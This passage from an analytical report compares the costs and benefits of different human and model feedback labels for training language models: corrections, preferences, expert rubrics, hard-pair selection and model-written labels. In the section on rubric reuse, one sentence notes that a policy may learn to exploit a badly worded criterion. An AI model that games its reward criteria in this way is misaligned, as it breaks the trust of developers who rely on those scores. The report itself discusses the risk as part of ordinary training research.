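| Model | Labelled items | Answers with any hallucination | Answers with a hallucinated object | Complex reasoning |
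|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin (starting model) | – | 74.7% | 33.6% | 97.7 |
| RLHF-V | 1,400 | 55.5% | 21.9% | 91.6 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 10,000 | 72.6% | 37.7% | 111.4 |

The 34.8% reduction is from the objects column, where the count fell from 49 answers to 32. The reduction for hallucinations of any kind was 26%.

If the two projects had reached the same quality, n_f/n_h would be 0.14, and corrections would save time as long as each took less than seven times as long as a preference. Corrections are probably fast enough. In the translation study by Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, correcting a sentence took a little over 50 seconds, so a 64-word answer of four sentences might take about 200 seconds to correct. At that speed, correcting 1,400 answers would take 78 hours, while 10,000 preferences at a minute each would take 167 hours.

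Differences other than the type of label could also have contributed to the 0.14. The two projects started from different models, and the RLHF-V training included two changes that needed no new labels. The researchers trained on an existing set of questions about pictures, which they found significantly reduced hallucination by itself, and they stopped cropping the training pictures. The corrections covered only factual errors, and RLHF-V's score for complex reasoning fell, whereas LLaVA-RLHF scored much higher on it. Preferences let annotators reward useful answers as well as accurate ones. These results support using corrections when a developer's main problem is hallucination, but they don't show how well 1,400 preferences from the same annotators would have worked.

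### Criteria that experts write once

A rubric is a list of criteria that a good answer to one prompt should meet. For the question about the train, the criteria might be that the answer gives 80 km/h, converts 45 minutes correctly and stays on topic. A language model then checks each answer against each criterion. A person is needed only to write the rubric, whereas ordinary aspect labels need a person for every answer.

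*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench (2025), a medical test set, or almost ten per conversation. Mehta and colleagues work at Surge AI, a company that sells labelling. Their own experts wrote 1,559 criteria for a public test of 75 prompts, and 10 to 40 criteria for each of 1,000 training prompts.

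Reusing criteria across models reduces the number that experts must write per answer scored. The public test has 1,559 criteria, about 21 per prompt, and Mehta and colleagues list results for 18 models. If every model answers every prompt once, those criteria produce 28,062 verdicts on 1,350 answers. The experts have then written about 1.2 criteria per answer, compared with 21 if only one model were tested. The true figure is lower, because the models must have answered at least some prompts more than once. One model passed 0.4% of the tasks, which is impossible with only 75 answers.

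*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that 20 clinicians spent 919 hours on 3,108 accepted rubrics. That is 17.7 minutes per rubric, or $29.50 at $100 an hour. The work took five months, so each clinician averaged about two hours a week. Projects that depend on busy experts can take a long time even when the total hours are modest.

Rubrics for legal questions cost far more. For *LexRubric* (2026), three legal experts worked in turn on the reference answer and rubric for each question, at $44.10 to $73.50 per expert. The total for 872 questions was about $154,000, or $177 each. However, the dataset has 12,337 criteria, an average of 19.01 per question, which implies only 649 questions. About a quarter of the annotated questions are apparently not in the dataset, which raises the cost to $237 for each question that is.

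Some projects have no recorded labelling cost. The six experts who wrote the rubrics for *ARISE-RL* (2026), a method for training AI agents, were colleagues who did the work as part of a research collaboration, without outside payment. Nobody recorded the cost of their time.

The next table divides the recorded prices by the number of answers scored with one rubric. It leaves out the computing cost of checking them.

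| Answers scored with each rubric | Clinical rubric | Legal rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $29.50 | $237 |
| 18 | $1.64 | $13.17 |
| 100 | $0.30 | $2.37 |
| 1,000 | $0.03 | $0.24 |

Reinforcement learning can easily use hundreds of answers per prompt, so the lower rows are realistic for training. In those rows, a rubric is much cheaper than paying experts to score every answer. The rows are harder to compare with the price of a preference, because a reward model trained on preferences can also score any number of answers. It can score answers to new prompts too, while a rubric covers only its own prompt. The break-even comparison of total hours therefore still applies.

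Mehta and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the 1,000 training prompts, and the share of criteria it met on unseen prompts rose by 15.5 points. That brought it within half a point of a model about 60 times larger that had not had this training. Its scores also rose by 8.4 and 10.1 points on two tests from other groups. Writing 1,000 rubrics would take 295 hours and cost $29,500 at the clinicians' speed, or cost $237,000 at the price of the legal rubrics. The researchers measured the gains against the model before training and did not compare them with gains from the same experts' preferences.

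As with step labels, scoring each criterion separately matters most when most outputs fail. The best of the 18 models met every criterion on only 40.4% of the tasks. A model that independently meets each of 20 criteria 95% of the time would pass 36% of tasks. For the model that passed 0.4% of the tasks, a pass-or-fail verdict carries only about 0.04 bits of information. Scoring by criterion still distinguishes an answer that meets 28 of 30 criteria from one that meets 15.

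Reuse also multiplies mistakes, because a badly worded criterion affects every answer to its prompt, while a wrong preference affects only one pair. A policy may also learn to exploit the bad criterion. *Rubricon* (2026), a study of automatic rubric writing, left out the chemistry part of one expert-written collection because it contained vague or hedged criteria and inconsistent demands for numerical precision. It also found that the human-written answers in HealthBench don't score highly on HealthBench's own criteria. The criteria may require more than a physician would normally write, or physicians may disagree about what belongs in an answer.

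Preventing such problems takes more expert time. Mehta and colleagues' experts graded a reference answer by hand and checked that the scoring model gave the same verdict. They then edited the answer so that the correct verdict changed, and checked that the model's verdict changed too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the model marked the words "his heart" as a violation, so the expert had to rewrite the criterion to specify repeated stressed consonants. A second expert then reviewed every rubric, so $29,500 probably underestimates the cost of the training set.

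### Sending people only the hard pairs

Developers can also save annotator time by letting a model label the easy items. For PRM800K, people saw mostly convincing solutions with wrong answers. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to preferences. A language model first labels every pair, and the researchers train a reward model on those labels. They then rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label. Strong agreement suggests that a pair is easy, so it keeps the language model's label. The method reverses the labels of the pairs with the strongest disagreement. People label the pairs ranked just above these, and the researchers train the next reward model on the corrected data.

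The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF, which has 161,000 pairs of chatbot answers, and TL;DR, which has 93,000 pairs of summaries. People labelled 6% of the HH-RLHF pairs (about 9,700) and 7% of the TL;DR pairs (about 6,500). Compared with using model labels alone, this raised the reward model's accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6% on HH-RLHF and from 78.8% to 88.0% on TL;DR. They then trained policies with DPO and used a language model to compare the policies' answers with the starting model's.

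| Source of the training labels | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Model only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, plus people on 6–7% of pairs chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Model, plus people on the 6–7% that the method chose | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People on all pairs | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The method's leads of 2.4 and 2.1 points over labelling everything by hand are close to what chance could produce with about 4,000 test prompts per dataset, so it is safer to treat the two as equal. Its lead over random selection on HH-RLHF is much clearer.

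Most of the benefit depended on how the researchers processed the labels. They repeated each human label four times in the training data and removed doubtful model labels. In a test on HH-RLHF without these two measures, five rounds of human labelling raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.8%. With them, the same number of human labels raised it to 87.7%. Hours of annotation in any format can therefore seem to add almost nothing if careless labels far outnumber careful ones.

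The simulated annotators gave ordinary preferences between whole answers, only fewer of them, so the gain is in label efficiency and none of the saved time went into finer labels. At 6% of the labels, the hard pairs would have to take more than 16 times as long as average ones to cancel the saving in hours, which seems unlikely. But *RLTHF* provides no timings, because no human annotators took part. The "human" labels came from the existing datasets, and the researchers had first trained a reward model on them and reversed the 20% to 25% that it disagreed with. Labels changed to match one reward model are probably easier for another to learn, so the accuracies may be too high.

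Collecting fine-grained labels only on hard pairs could make them more affordable. Marking spans took CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators 36 extra seconds per pair. At that rate, it would add 1,610 hours for all of HH-RLHF and 97 hours for the 9,700 selected hard pairs. Whether span labels on the hard pairs would add anything is untested.

Selection doesn't always favour hard pairs. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) draws answers from 30 language models and chooses two per prompt for comparison. Its best methods favour pairs with a large expected gap in quality, and match earlier approaches with as little as one sixth of the labelled data. A language model gave the labels. People would probably judge such lopsided pairs quickly, so if they did the labelling, the saving in hours could be larger than sixfold.

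### Model-written labels as the cheaper rival

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) estimated that preference labels from a model cost less than a tenth as much as human ones, and people liked the summaries trained on each equally well. The gap is now much wider for detailed labels. *RubiCap* (2026) paid about $628 for model-written criteria on 50,000 pictures, including the cost of the example captions used to write them. *RULER* (2026) paid $2,013 for rubrics on 30,737 drawing prompts. Both projects wrote the criteria once and reused them throughout training.

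| Project | Item | Price from people | Price from a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* (planning example) | Preference pair | $0.50 | $0.05 |
| *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* | Rubric | $29.50 | $0.02 |
| *RubiCap* | Picture (people write captions, the model criteria) | $5–10 | $0.013 |
| *RULER* | Rubric | – | $0.066 |

By these prices, a clinician's rubric costs about 60 times as much as a human preference, while a model's rubric costs about as much as a model's preference or less. The items differ too much to give exact ratios, but the pattern makes sense because people write much more slowly than models. Model labelling therefore removes most of the extra cost of detail and raises c_h/c_f to somewhere near 1.

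Human labels of either kind are worth their price only if they are better than a model's. In the clinical study, rankings based on the model's rubrics came to agree with rankings based on the clinicians' rubrics in later experiments. The preference project found a larger difference between models and people. Filtering by language models alone raised its reward model's score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. On objective questions, models alone matched the project's verified labels 75% of the time, people without tools 81%, and models given similar human-labelled pairs as examples 93%. The 93% figure is probably inflated, because the people who produced the verified labels had used language models themselves.
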